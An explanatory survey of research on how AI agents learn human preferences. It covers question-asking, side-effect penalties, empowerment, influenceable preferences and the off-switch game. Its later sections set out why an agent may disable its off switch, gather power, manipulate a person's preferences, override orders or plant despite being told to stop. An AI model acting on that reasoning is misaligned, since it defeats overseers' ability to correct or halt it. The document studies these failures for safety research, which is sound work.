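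The team tested the algorithm on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis. The women could have either of two tests, both of which raise the risk of miscarriage, or no test. Clinicians had often applied one set of utilities to everyone, and so recommended testing for all women over 35. The model had 108 possible outcomes, yet with the looser of two stopping thresholds the algorithm needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some women would have fared much worse than average, with a loss of up to 0.28 under the looser threshold.

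The algorithm also tended to ask easy questions. People make the most mistakes near their point of indifference, and the first question was on average 0.41 away from that point. Choosing a treatment often requires knowing only which side of a distant cutoff the utility lies on, whereas measuring the utility precisely requires asking about gambles close to indifference.

### When no single question helps

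Chajewska and colleagues' algorithm values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier gives an example of how this can go wrong. Six items are arranged in a circle, and a user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. Items she likes are worth about 0.95 to her and the others about 0.05. The system can choose any neighbouring pair, from which she gets one item at random, or a safe seventh item worth about 0.75.

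If the system asks whether she likes one particular item and she says yes, two pairs are still possible, and choosing either is worth about 0.73 on average, slightly less than the safe item. If she says no, four pairs remain and the average is lower. No single reply changes the choice, so every question has a value of zero and the system asks nothing. Yet three reliable answers are always enough to identify the pair, which raises the result from 0.75 to 0.95. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, asking for them lowers the result by at most 0.06.

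Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation as a POMDP, in which the hidden state is the person's utility function. The agent's possible actions are its questions and its final decisions, and a final decision ends the process. The value of holding belief P is then

V(P) = max { max E[U(a)], max [ −c(q) + γ · Σ P(r | q) · V(P_r) ] }

Here c(q) is the cost of question q, P_r is the belief after reply r, and γ is a discount factor. The first option is to decide now, and the second is to ask the best question and continue. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of the questions that may follow it.

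There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Boutilier had to approximate V. His program generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. Wang and Boutilier choose questions to reduce minimax regret, the largest shortfall the person could suffer, without using probabilities over preferences.

### Paying to see each reward

In these interviews, all the questions come before the decision, but many agents act repeatedly and could ask for an opinion each time. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that receives a reward after every action but sees it only if it takes a penalty c. The agent aims to maximise its total reward, seen and unseen, minus these penalties. The rewards might be patients' outcomes in a clinical trial, which doctors can measure only with expensive tests.

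In the simplest case, the agent chooses among a few actions for a fixed number of rounds, and each action has an unknown average reward. For example, a caretaker might replant a flower bed every month, with the option of paying for the owner to come and rate it. If he skips a rating, he faces next month's choice with the same evidence and less time to use what he learns, so a rating must be worth less than it was. The best plan is therefore to pay for ratings for some time and then stop for good.

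Knowing when to stop is hard, and the usual rules for exploring do not help. An optimistic agent assumes each action is as good as the evidence allows. This normally works because the agent tries uncertain actions and loses its optimism if they disappoint. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. But under every hypothesis, planting lavender and paying for a rating is worse by exactly c than planting it without one, so the caretaker cannot use either rule to decide when to pay. If he does not pay, he learns nothing about whether she likes lavender by planting it.

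Calculating the value of one more rating is not enough either. A single rating rarely changes which planting looks best, so its calculated value is often close to zero and the agent stops asking too early, the same mistake as in Boutilier's circle.

Having to give up reward for feedback also makes the problem harder in the long run. An agent that sees its rewards for free can compare two nearly equal actions with little loss, because the worse one is only slightly worse. But if each observation subtracts c from its reward, the comparison causes a large loss however small the difference between the actions. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret then grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 460 instead of 100 for 10,000 rounds.

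Krueger and colleagues propose that the agent estimate how many observations it would take for the second-best action to overtake the best. The agent observes only if the total cost of those observations is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with observation costs of 2 and 50, this rule came close to the best competing rule but never beat it, though it performed more consistently across the two costs.

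Krueger and colleagues also tested agents that move between states. One environment is a long corridor that forks at the end. The agent must walk down the corridor whatever it decides, so it should look only at the two rewards beyond the fork, however unsure it is about the others. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did well here. In a plain chain of states, however, they looked too often and did worse than a method that chose a single number of looks for every state. When each look carried a large penalty, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

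*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) considers an assistant that oversees a junior doctor. For each patient, the assistant can accept the junior's diagnosis, replace it with its own for a penalty, or ask a senior doctor for a larger penalty. It learns the right diagnosis only when it asks the senior doctor, so if it becomes confident too early and stops asking, it no longer gets the evidence that would correct it. The paper's method therefore counts the expected improvement in later diagnoses as part of the benefit of asking, and it outperformed comparable methods on several datasets. The model assumes that the senior doctor is always right.

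### Rewards that nobody reports

Sometimes no amount of asking will reveal the reward. In a *monitored Markov decision process*, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent may have to act on the monitor to see more. For example, the caretaker might have to repair the gate before the owner can come in and judge the flower beds.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show in *Beyond Optimism* that an optimistic agent may stop exploring too soon. Repairing the gate is hard work and pleases nobody by itself, so an agent that always takes the most promising action may never do it, and may never find out what the owner thinks of the beds. Parisi and colleagues give an exploration strategy that is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy even when rewards are not always visible.

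An optimistic agent may also never stop pursuing a reward it cannot observe. Suppose the owner cares what grows in a walled-off corner of the garden but will never see it. The caretaker hopes she would love a topiary peacock there. She never tells him otherwise, so he keeps clipping it year after year. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this problem and offers a two-part remedy. The agent assumes the worst about any reward it has not observed, so the walled corner no longer attracts it. But this alone would make it avoid everything new, so the algorithm alternates with exploration that aims only to observe rewards for the first time. The agent is then pessimistic only about rewards it has tried and failed to see.

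By being this pessimistic, the caretaker gives up something good if the owner would have loved the peacock, and he will never find out that he did.

### Robots that choose their questions

*Active reward learning* applies these ideas to robots, usually by having the robot ask people to compare two behaviours. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) tested a simulated car that could ask its user to choose between two manoeuvres, such as slowing down and overtaking. The car began with a range of possible driving preferences and updated their probabilities after each answer, using the Boltzmann model of human choice. It asked only if the estimated value of the best question exceeded a set threshold.

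The team compared this rule with asking at random and with asking whenever the value of the best manoeuvre was very uncertain. In a study with 22 people, each drove five trips with each method:

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
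| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Under the uncertainty rule, the car mostly repeated its questions. It asked about the two manoeuvres that looked best, then asked again if the answer left its uncertainty above the threshold. The value-of-information rule avoids this repetition because a question loses its value once the answer can no longer change the car's choice. People rated the value-of-information car higher than the random one on all five survey questions. Compared with the uncertainty-rule car, the difference was statistically significant only for the timing of questions.

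Like Chajewska and colleagues, Myers and colleagues value each question as if no more will follow. They also assume that people answer immediately, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in city traffic.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. A standard robot treats both distances as evidence of what the person wants, then wastes its first questions correcting the mistake.

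Merker and colleagues' robot sorts the task's features into three groups before it asks anything. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated carefully, discards what it learned about those she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, hardly matter. It then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. Choosing questions this way works as a substitute for calculating the value of information because the remaining uncertainty is mostly about features that affect the task.

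In simulations of 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the robot's reward was on average 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method's after five questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrator had neglected two features. But the robot can sort the features wrongly, and it then throws away good evidence and starts from a worse position.

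The team then asked 12 people to answer ten questions for each of two versions of the coffee task. Sorting the features and telling people which feature the robot was unsure about each significantly improved what the robot learned, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct sorting, so the result does not show how well people and the robot would do if the robot had to work out the sorting itself.

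### Errors in the answers

All these methods depend on an estimate of how reliable the answers are. Boutilier's model gives each type of question a fixed chance of a wrong answer, set at 3 per cent in most of his experiments. If the estimate is right, the agent can ignore a useless reply, so a question never does harm beyond its cost. A wrong estimate removes this protection. Suppose the caretaker believes the owner's replies are 90 per cent accurate when the true figure is 60 per cent. He plants whatever she names and gets an expected value of 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2, but planting an orchard without asking would have given him 4. With these payoffs, trusting her reply is worse than planting an orchard whenever its real accuracy is below 70 per cent.

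Asking the same question again helps only if the mistakes are independent. A second letter may clear up a misreading of the first, but it will not correct the owner's mistaken idea of how much she would enjoy a meadow.

The order of questions matters because people tire. Chajewska and colleagues note that people find gamble questions hard, need training to answer them, and often give inconsistent answers even then. Suppose the caretaker asks about roses first, and this lowers the owner's accuracy on the next question from 90 to 75 per cent. The question about the field is then worth 1.3 instead of 4, so asking the useless question first loses 2.7 in value, on top of the postage. Chajewska and colleagues suggest assigning a larger penalty to questions near the point of indifference, and a smaller one to a second question about the same outcome, because the person already has that outcome in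 mind.

Inattention is harder to handle because it affects only some parts of an answer. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own reliability number in the Boltzmann formula. If a feature's number is zero, the person answers as if that feature did not exist. Suppose the caretaker sends the owner two plans, an orchard by the house and a meadow by the road, and she thinks only about the distance. If he assumes she considered everything, he will take her choice of the nearer plan as evidence that she likes orchards.

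Telling people what to consider reduces this problem but changes their answers. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, directing attention to a single neglected feature helped at first but later made the robot worse. The answers showed how much the person cared about that feature but not how she weighed it against the others, so the robot gave it too much weight. In the user study, explanations made the questions easier and reduced the workload, but people did not significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over everything else.

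Even the order of the gambles can change the utilities people report. Chajewska and colleagues cite research in which the answers depended on whether the interviewer lowered the odds step by step or jumped between high and low values. Measuring the same person's utilities in other ways also gave very different results. Laidlaw and Russell argue that people may judge abstract comparisons differently from choices they actually face, and see this as a reason to learn from real decisions where possible.

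A leading question can also make an agent stop asking too soon. Suppose the caretaker writes, "Shall I go ahead with the orchard?" An orchard lover says yes 90 per cent of the time, but a meadow lover who dislikes refusing says yes half the time. If the caretaker treats the letter as neutral, a yes raises his probability for orchards to 0.95, and he concludes that a second letter is worth nothing. The correct probability is 0.81, at which a neutral second letter is worth about 1.8.

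## Acting before the preference is revealed

Sometimes an agent can do nothing to learn a preference sooner. Suppose the owner of the field is at sea, where no letter can reach her, and will say which planting she wants when she lands in the spring. Until then, the caretaker has to decide what to do without her answer, and some of his choices would make it useless when it comes.

### Option value

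Suppose the caretaker can never undo a planting, and the field yields nothing while he waits. He then gets the 2 for leaving the field alone only if he never plants it. If he waits, he will plant what she wants and get 10 after a delay. With a discount factor of d for the delay, waiting is worth 10d today. Planting an orchard now is worth 4, so waiting is better only if d exceeds 0.4.

At d = 0.9, waiting is worth 9. A caretaker who forgot that an answer was coming would expect to plant the orchard in the spring anyway, so he would value waiting at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and plant at once. The difference of 5.4 is the gain from being able to use her answer. It equals the value of a perfect answer, 6, discounted for the delay. Economists call this gain option value, or quasi-option value.

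Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when better information about the benefits will come later. They found that even a planner with no aversion to risk should be more reluctant to develop than if they simply replaced each uncertain cost and benefit with its average. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, called this the irreversibility effect.

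The size of the effect depends on the cost of undoing a mistake. Suppose a planting's value builds up evenly over time, and the caretaker could dig up the trees in the spring at a cost of c. At d = 0.9, a tenth of the value comes before her answer. Planting an orchard at once is worth 10 if she wants one and −1 + 0.9 × (10 − c) if she wants a meadow, for an average of 9.4 − 0.27c. This beats waiting when c is below about 1.5, so he should plant now if young trees are easy to dig up.

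Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who are unsure of their own future tastes. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may prefer one that serves both fish and meat, although she will eat only one of them. Kreps considered how a person ranks whole menus. If a larger menu is never worse, and one further consistency condition holds, the person acts as if she scored each menu A by

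V(A) = Σ max u_s(a)

where the sum runs over her possible future tastes s, and the maximum is over the items a on the menu. If each taste's numbers include its probability, a field that can still become an orchard or a meadow scores 10. A field that can only become an orchard or stay bare scores 7.6, and one already planted with an orchard scores 4. The theorem cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strongly the person would feel about it, so it leaves the problem of a common scale where it was.

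### A goal that arrives late

Turner and colleagues put the caretaker's problem into a *delayed specification assistance game*. As in any assistance game, the agent starts with a distribution D over reward functions, and only the human knows the true one. Here she does nothing until a random time t, when she states the whole function. Her actions have no other effect on the world, and the agent can neither change t nor learn anything sooner. Once it knows the goal, it follows the best policy for that goal. What remains is to choose a policy for the time before t, and the value of such a policy is

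E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t V_D(s_t) ]

Here R̄ is the average reward function, γ is the per-step discount factor, and s_i is the state after i steps. V_D(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s if it knew the goal, averaged over the possible goals. V_D is 10 for the bare field and 4 once the field has an orchard. Turner and colleagues call a rescaled version of V_D the agent's POWER.

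If the human has the same probability p of speaking at every step, the problem is much easier to solve. The agent can treat (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV_D(s) as an ordinary reward function with discount factor (1 − p)γ, and solve a Markov decision process with no hidden part.

Suppose nobody knows when the owner will land, but she has a chance p of writing at the end of each season, and the caretaker discounts each season by 0.95. Waiting is then worth 10 × 0.95p / (0.05 + 0.95p). At p = 0.1 this is about 6.6, and it stays above the orchard's 4 until p falls to about 0.035. A caretaker who is certain of p never has a reason to stop waiting once he has started, because a silent season doesn't change the value of waiting. If he is unsure of p, her silence is evidence that p is low, and eventually he should plant.

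### Penalties for closing off other goals

Turner and colleagues designed the game to explain methods that researchers were already using against side effects. A robot with a reward for crossing a room may break a vase on the way, because the reward does not mention vases. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes specification as a series of rounds in which designers give a robot a reward, watch what goes wrong and correct it. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. His method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), therefore penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals:

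R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

R is the reward the designer specified, and Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on the i-th of n auxiliary goals after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with how well it could do after doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The auxiliary goals can be random. The hope is that keeping the agent able to pursue many random goals will also keep it able to pursue the right one.

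The exact solution of the delayed specification game has a similar form. It is the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the ability lost compared with doing nothing, where p is the chance that the human speaks at each step. That weight is 0.11 when p is 0.1, and 1 when p is 0.5. So the sooner the correction is likely to come, the more the agent should protect other goals. Turner and colleagues did not derive AUP from the game, and they describe the choice of baseline and of the absolute value as more art than science.

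Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that an unknown second task will follow the current one in the same surroundings. Each possible second task is to reach a particular state of the world. The agent earns extra reward for how quickly it could complete the second task, averaged over all the possibilities. An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to the starting state, which fails when the current task is itself irreversible. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent loses that reward once it breaks the eggs, so the reward no longer gives it a reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

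The extra reward creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. If a person is about to eat a piece of sushi, future tasks involving that sushi will become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. This happens partly because the distribution over tasks treats every state as an equally likely goal, even though the person's reaching for the sushi is good evidence of what she wants. Krakovna and colleagues keep the distribution and add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent could complete a task in n steps and the baseline would leave it n′ steps away, the agent earns γ^max(n, n′), so it gains nothing from being closer to completing the task than it would have been under the baseline. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

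The baseline also has to start at the right moment. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping may let in a wind that will knock over a vase. AUP usually compares each action with doing nothing from then on. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues start their baseline at the beginning of the task, when the door was shut, so their agent has a reason to close it.

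### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in two small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck. In the other, a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. After ten steps, they replaced the specified goal with one the agent had never seen and calculated how much reward it could still collect. Over 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent could collect more than an ordinary agent on 78 per cent in the crate world but only 49 per cent in the world with the person, where the median difference was almost zero. They could not explain why the results differed between the two worlds.

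AUP did far better on the designers' intended goal, which penalised the side effect, leading by 472 and 495 points. It was built for such cases, so the more interesting result is that it lost only 2 and 20 points when that goal was reversed. It had therefore kept the ability to pursue either that goal or its opposite.

Krakovna and colleagues counted interference in a grid world set in a sushi restaurant and side effects in four other grid worlds. Two of those four contain boxes that the agent can wedge against walls while collecting coins.

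| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world. The neural network could handle that world but still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. These worlds are tiny, and each has one obvious thing not to break.

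### Whether the agent gathers power

V_D measures what the agent could achieve, so it rises when the agent gains control over other people's resources. A caretaker who keeps the only key to the gate, buys up the nursery's saplings and rents the field next door will be better prepared for whatever the owner asks. But the neighbours will have fewer saplings, and the owner will have to ask the caretaker to let her in.

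Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that raises its own POWER may stop people from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach. Their game leaves out this danger because the human's message always gets through. Turner also proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation.

This objection is strong against the exact solution of the game, but weaker against the practical methods, because they treat gains in ability differently:

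| Method | Agent gains ability | Agent loses ability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution of the delayed specification game | Rewarded | Penalised |
| Future tasks with a baseline | No effect | Penalised |
| AUP | Penalised | Penalised |

There is little evidence that AUP's penalty on gains matters. Turner and colleagues also ran a version without the absolute value, which penalizes gains and rewards losses, and it behaved the same as the original in both grid worlds.

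Another limitation of a baseline is that it protects people's plans only if those plans would have gone ahead while the agent did nothing. If the owner takes away the caretaker's spade because the caretaker is digging in the wrong place, the baseline doesn't include that event, because in the baseline the caretaker never dug. Losing the spade lowers the caretaker's score, so he has a reason to hold on to it.

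### Preserving the human's options instead

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that AUP and related methods measure the options an action closes off for the agent, when they should measure those it closes off for people. The usual measure of a person's options is *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that her actions can carry about the later state of the world. If she can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ k bits. The owner has about 1.6 bits while the field can still become an orchard, become a meadow or stay bare, and zero once the caretaker has planted it permanently.

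An agent can raise this number without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) describes an agent that clears a path so that a person can reach her goal herself. It tested the idea with real users, though its method cannot beat an assistant that knows the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates empowerment with a neural network technique that suits larger problems. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants by training a language model to write the longest stretch of text that another model can readily predict and then stop, leaving the design decisions to the programmer.

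Counting options ignores how much each one matters. If the caretaker had to choose between keeping both plantings possible and keeping eight gate colours possible, empowerment would favour the gate, because eight options count as 3 bits and two count as 1. Maximising empowerment can also hinder someone who wants to commit to one course. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk, since pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others.

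Heitzig and Potham replace the information measure with one based on goals. For every goal g that a person might have, they estimate the discounted probability C_g that she would attain it, given how people actually behave and the mistakes they make. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C_g²

If a person can attain two goals for certain, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she has an even chance of attaining each of four goals, the sum is 1 and her power is zero, so the measure gives more weight to reliable options. The scores of different people are combined so that those with little power count most.

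The 2026 paper derives, in stylised cases, how an agent would behave if it tended to choose actions that increase this measure. It would not offer more options than a person can handle, and it would ask for confirmation before an irreversible act if the order might be a mistake. For example, if people err 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, it asks once and then obeys. Such an agent could still gain power by accident, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gave algorithms for computing a measure of this kind. The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

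Whose options the agent preserves can matter as much as how it measures them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in random 5 × 5 grid worlds and trained the assistant to help only the user. In 27 to 96 per cent of worlds, depending on what the assistant could do and on its objective, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random.

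The assistant that reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of worlds inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in only 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to suppress, while the second already allowed for random movement. Middling rates are harder to interpret because they count any drop, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could still score near 50 per cent.

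In a preliminary test, the assistant was trained to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 worlds where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

### When the preference changes

Reasoning about option value assumes that the caretaker's earlier actions won't change the owner's answer. This is true in the delayed specification game because the goal is fixed by a draw at the start. Real preferences change, however, and an agent's actions may be one of the causes.

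Suppose the owner is back and wants a meadow, but the soil suits trees, so a meadow is worth only 5 to her. She values an orchard at −10. If the caretaker praises orchards often enough, she will come to want one, and will then value an orchard at 10 and a meadow at −10. He loses nothing by persuading her. If he aims to satisfy the preferences she will end up with, he will persuade her and plant an orchard.

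Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that the agent's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world. The agent then needs a rule for which version of the person judges each outcome. They compare eight, which give the caretaker different instructions:

| Criterion | Which version of her judges | What he does | Main weakness |
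|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her taste at each moment | Persuades her, plants an orchard | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Her taste at the end | Persuades her, plants an orchard | Ignores every earlier version |
| Initial | Her taste at the start | Plants a meadow | Can lock in a taste she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without him | Plants a meadow | Gives up on helping her tastes improve further |
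| Constrained real-time | Her taste at each moment, which he may not alter | Plants a meadow | May leave little he can do |
| Myopic | Her present taste, one step ahead | Plants a meadow | Cannot plan, and may still influence her |
| Privileged | One version that the designer picks, perhaps an idealised one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves the field alone | Often permits only inaction |

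Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows only policies that every version of the person likes at least as well as inaction. The owner's present taste rules out the orchard. But the caretaker could persuade her to prefer the orchard, so that possible taste also counts, and it rules out the meadow. He therefore can't give her the meadow she wants now, because he could change her mind, even if he never does.

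An agent that judges its actions by a person's initial preferences may still change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable at every step by his new preferences.

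Making the agent look less far ahead reduces some kinds of influence and worsens others. In another of their examples, a recommender system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores -100 by his original preferences and each later step scores +100 by his new ones, so under the real-time criterion the total becomes positive at the third step. A system that looked less far ahead would leave him alone. But clickbait raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so only a short-sighted system chooses it.

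Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems already roughly follow these criteria. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time criterion. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers comes close to the final one, which would help explain why such models flatter their users. The correspondences are loose, and the examples prove that each criterion can fail, but not how often. But the agent in the examples knows every possible preference and exactly how its actions change them, so better information would not make the criteria agree.

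Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids part of this problem. It counts the owner's ability to attain every goal she might have, so the caretaker gains nothing directly by changing her goal. He might still mislead her about other people. Heitzig and Potham expect that their agent could give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to get what they want.

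## Accepting correction, and what happens when learning stops

An owner who is present can state her wishes and can also stop the caretaker before he plants. But he may be able to prevent this, for instance by locking the gate and planting before she arrives. Designers of AI systems face the same problem with the off switch. An agent usually cannot achieve its goal once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it places no value on its own survival.

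### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this problem to one decision. An agent has a plan and can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off;
- announce the plan and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the agent off.

Let U be what the plan is worth to the human, on a scale where switching the agent off counts as 0. She knows U, and the agent has only a probability distribution over it. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows a plan worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) · U], because a veto yields 0. Without her, the agent can get the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

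Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose she allows every good plan and vetoes every bad one. Let G be the expected gain from good plans and L the expected harm from bad ones, so E[U] = G − L. Waiting is worth G because her veto removes the harm, and Δ is the smaller of G and L. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

In the field example, the caretaker plans to plant an orchard, and the owner can veto the plan, which leaves the field as it is. An owner who wants an orchard lets him plant and gets 10, while one who wants a meadow stops him and gets 2. Deferring to the owner is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 4 for planting at once. This gain of 3.6 is less than the 6 that a full answer would add, because a veto ends the job and an owner who wants a meadow never gets one.

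The result depends on her choice being linked to U. If lightning struck the switch at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of the values of planting and stopping, which cannot exceed the better of the two.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e. A mistaken veto lowers the value by 8 for an orchard lover, and a mistaken approval lowers it by 12 for a meadow lover. Deferring is then worth 7.6 − (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 12)e, or 7.6 − 9.2e. When e exceeds about 0.39, this falls below 4, and the caretaker does better by planting without deferring to her.

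The more confident he is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| His probability that she wants an orchard | Gain from deferring if she never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the last row holds in general, because an agent that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result with a different model of human error. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an agent must represent its own uncertainty to stay under a fallible person's supervision. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not represent its uncertainty.

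For an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term raises the value of deferring when the agent is unsure and her choices track value closely. The second is the loss the agent would expect if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's choices are no guide to what is best, so it should not offer her an off switch.

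A designer could strengthen the incentive to accept correction by making the agent less sure than the evidence warrants. But in the paper's calculations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption of a perfectly rational human and studies a robot that receives a new order at every step. The robot infers the human's preference from all her orders so far and does what is best for her according to that estimate. The paper proves that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. For example, if years of orders have shown that the owner wants trees,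 the robot plants trees even if she absent-mindedly asks for meadow seed one morning.

Within the model, such disobedience is good for her, because on average the optimal robot never leaves her worse off than a blindly obedient one would. But the proof assumes that the robot knows which features of an outcome she might care about. In simulations, robots that left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that included irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did well.

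Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot also infers a preference from that order alone and checks whether acting on that preference would have meant following the order. If it often would not have, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this method improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

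### Fully updated deference

A well-known objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty is that the agent may find a way to end that uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the standard statement of the objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

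The agent defers because the human's choice carries information that it lacks, but it might get the same information another way and then act alone. Suppose the caretaker could lock the gate, read the owner's old letters, and then plant what they show she wants. If the letters make her wishes certain, and the delay from reading them multiplies the value of planting by d, this plan is worth 10d, which is more than the 7.6 from deferring whenever d is above 0.76. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the off switch is the only source of information, but they note that an agent with other sources might disable it, learn more and then decide.

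Even before it has learned anything, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can foresee that it will later know enough to do better alone.

An agent that has learned all it can may still be uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer makes it defer. By the averaging result, an agent that expects to learn nothing more acts as if it had one fixed utility function, the average of those it still considers possible. If that average is wrong, the agent resists correction just as it would if a designer had given it the wrong goal.

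For example, suppose the caretaker assumes the owner meant every word of her letters, so he is 99 per cent sure that she wants an orchard. In fact, she praised orchards to please her father. She now tells him to stop, but he believes she makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time. Her objection therefore lowers his confidence only to 84 per cent. Planting is best whenever his confidence is above 60 per cent, so he plants.

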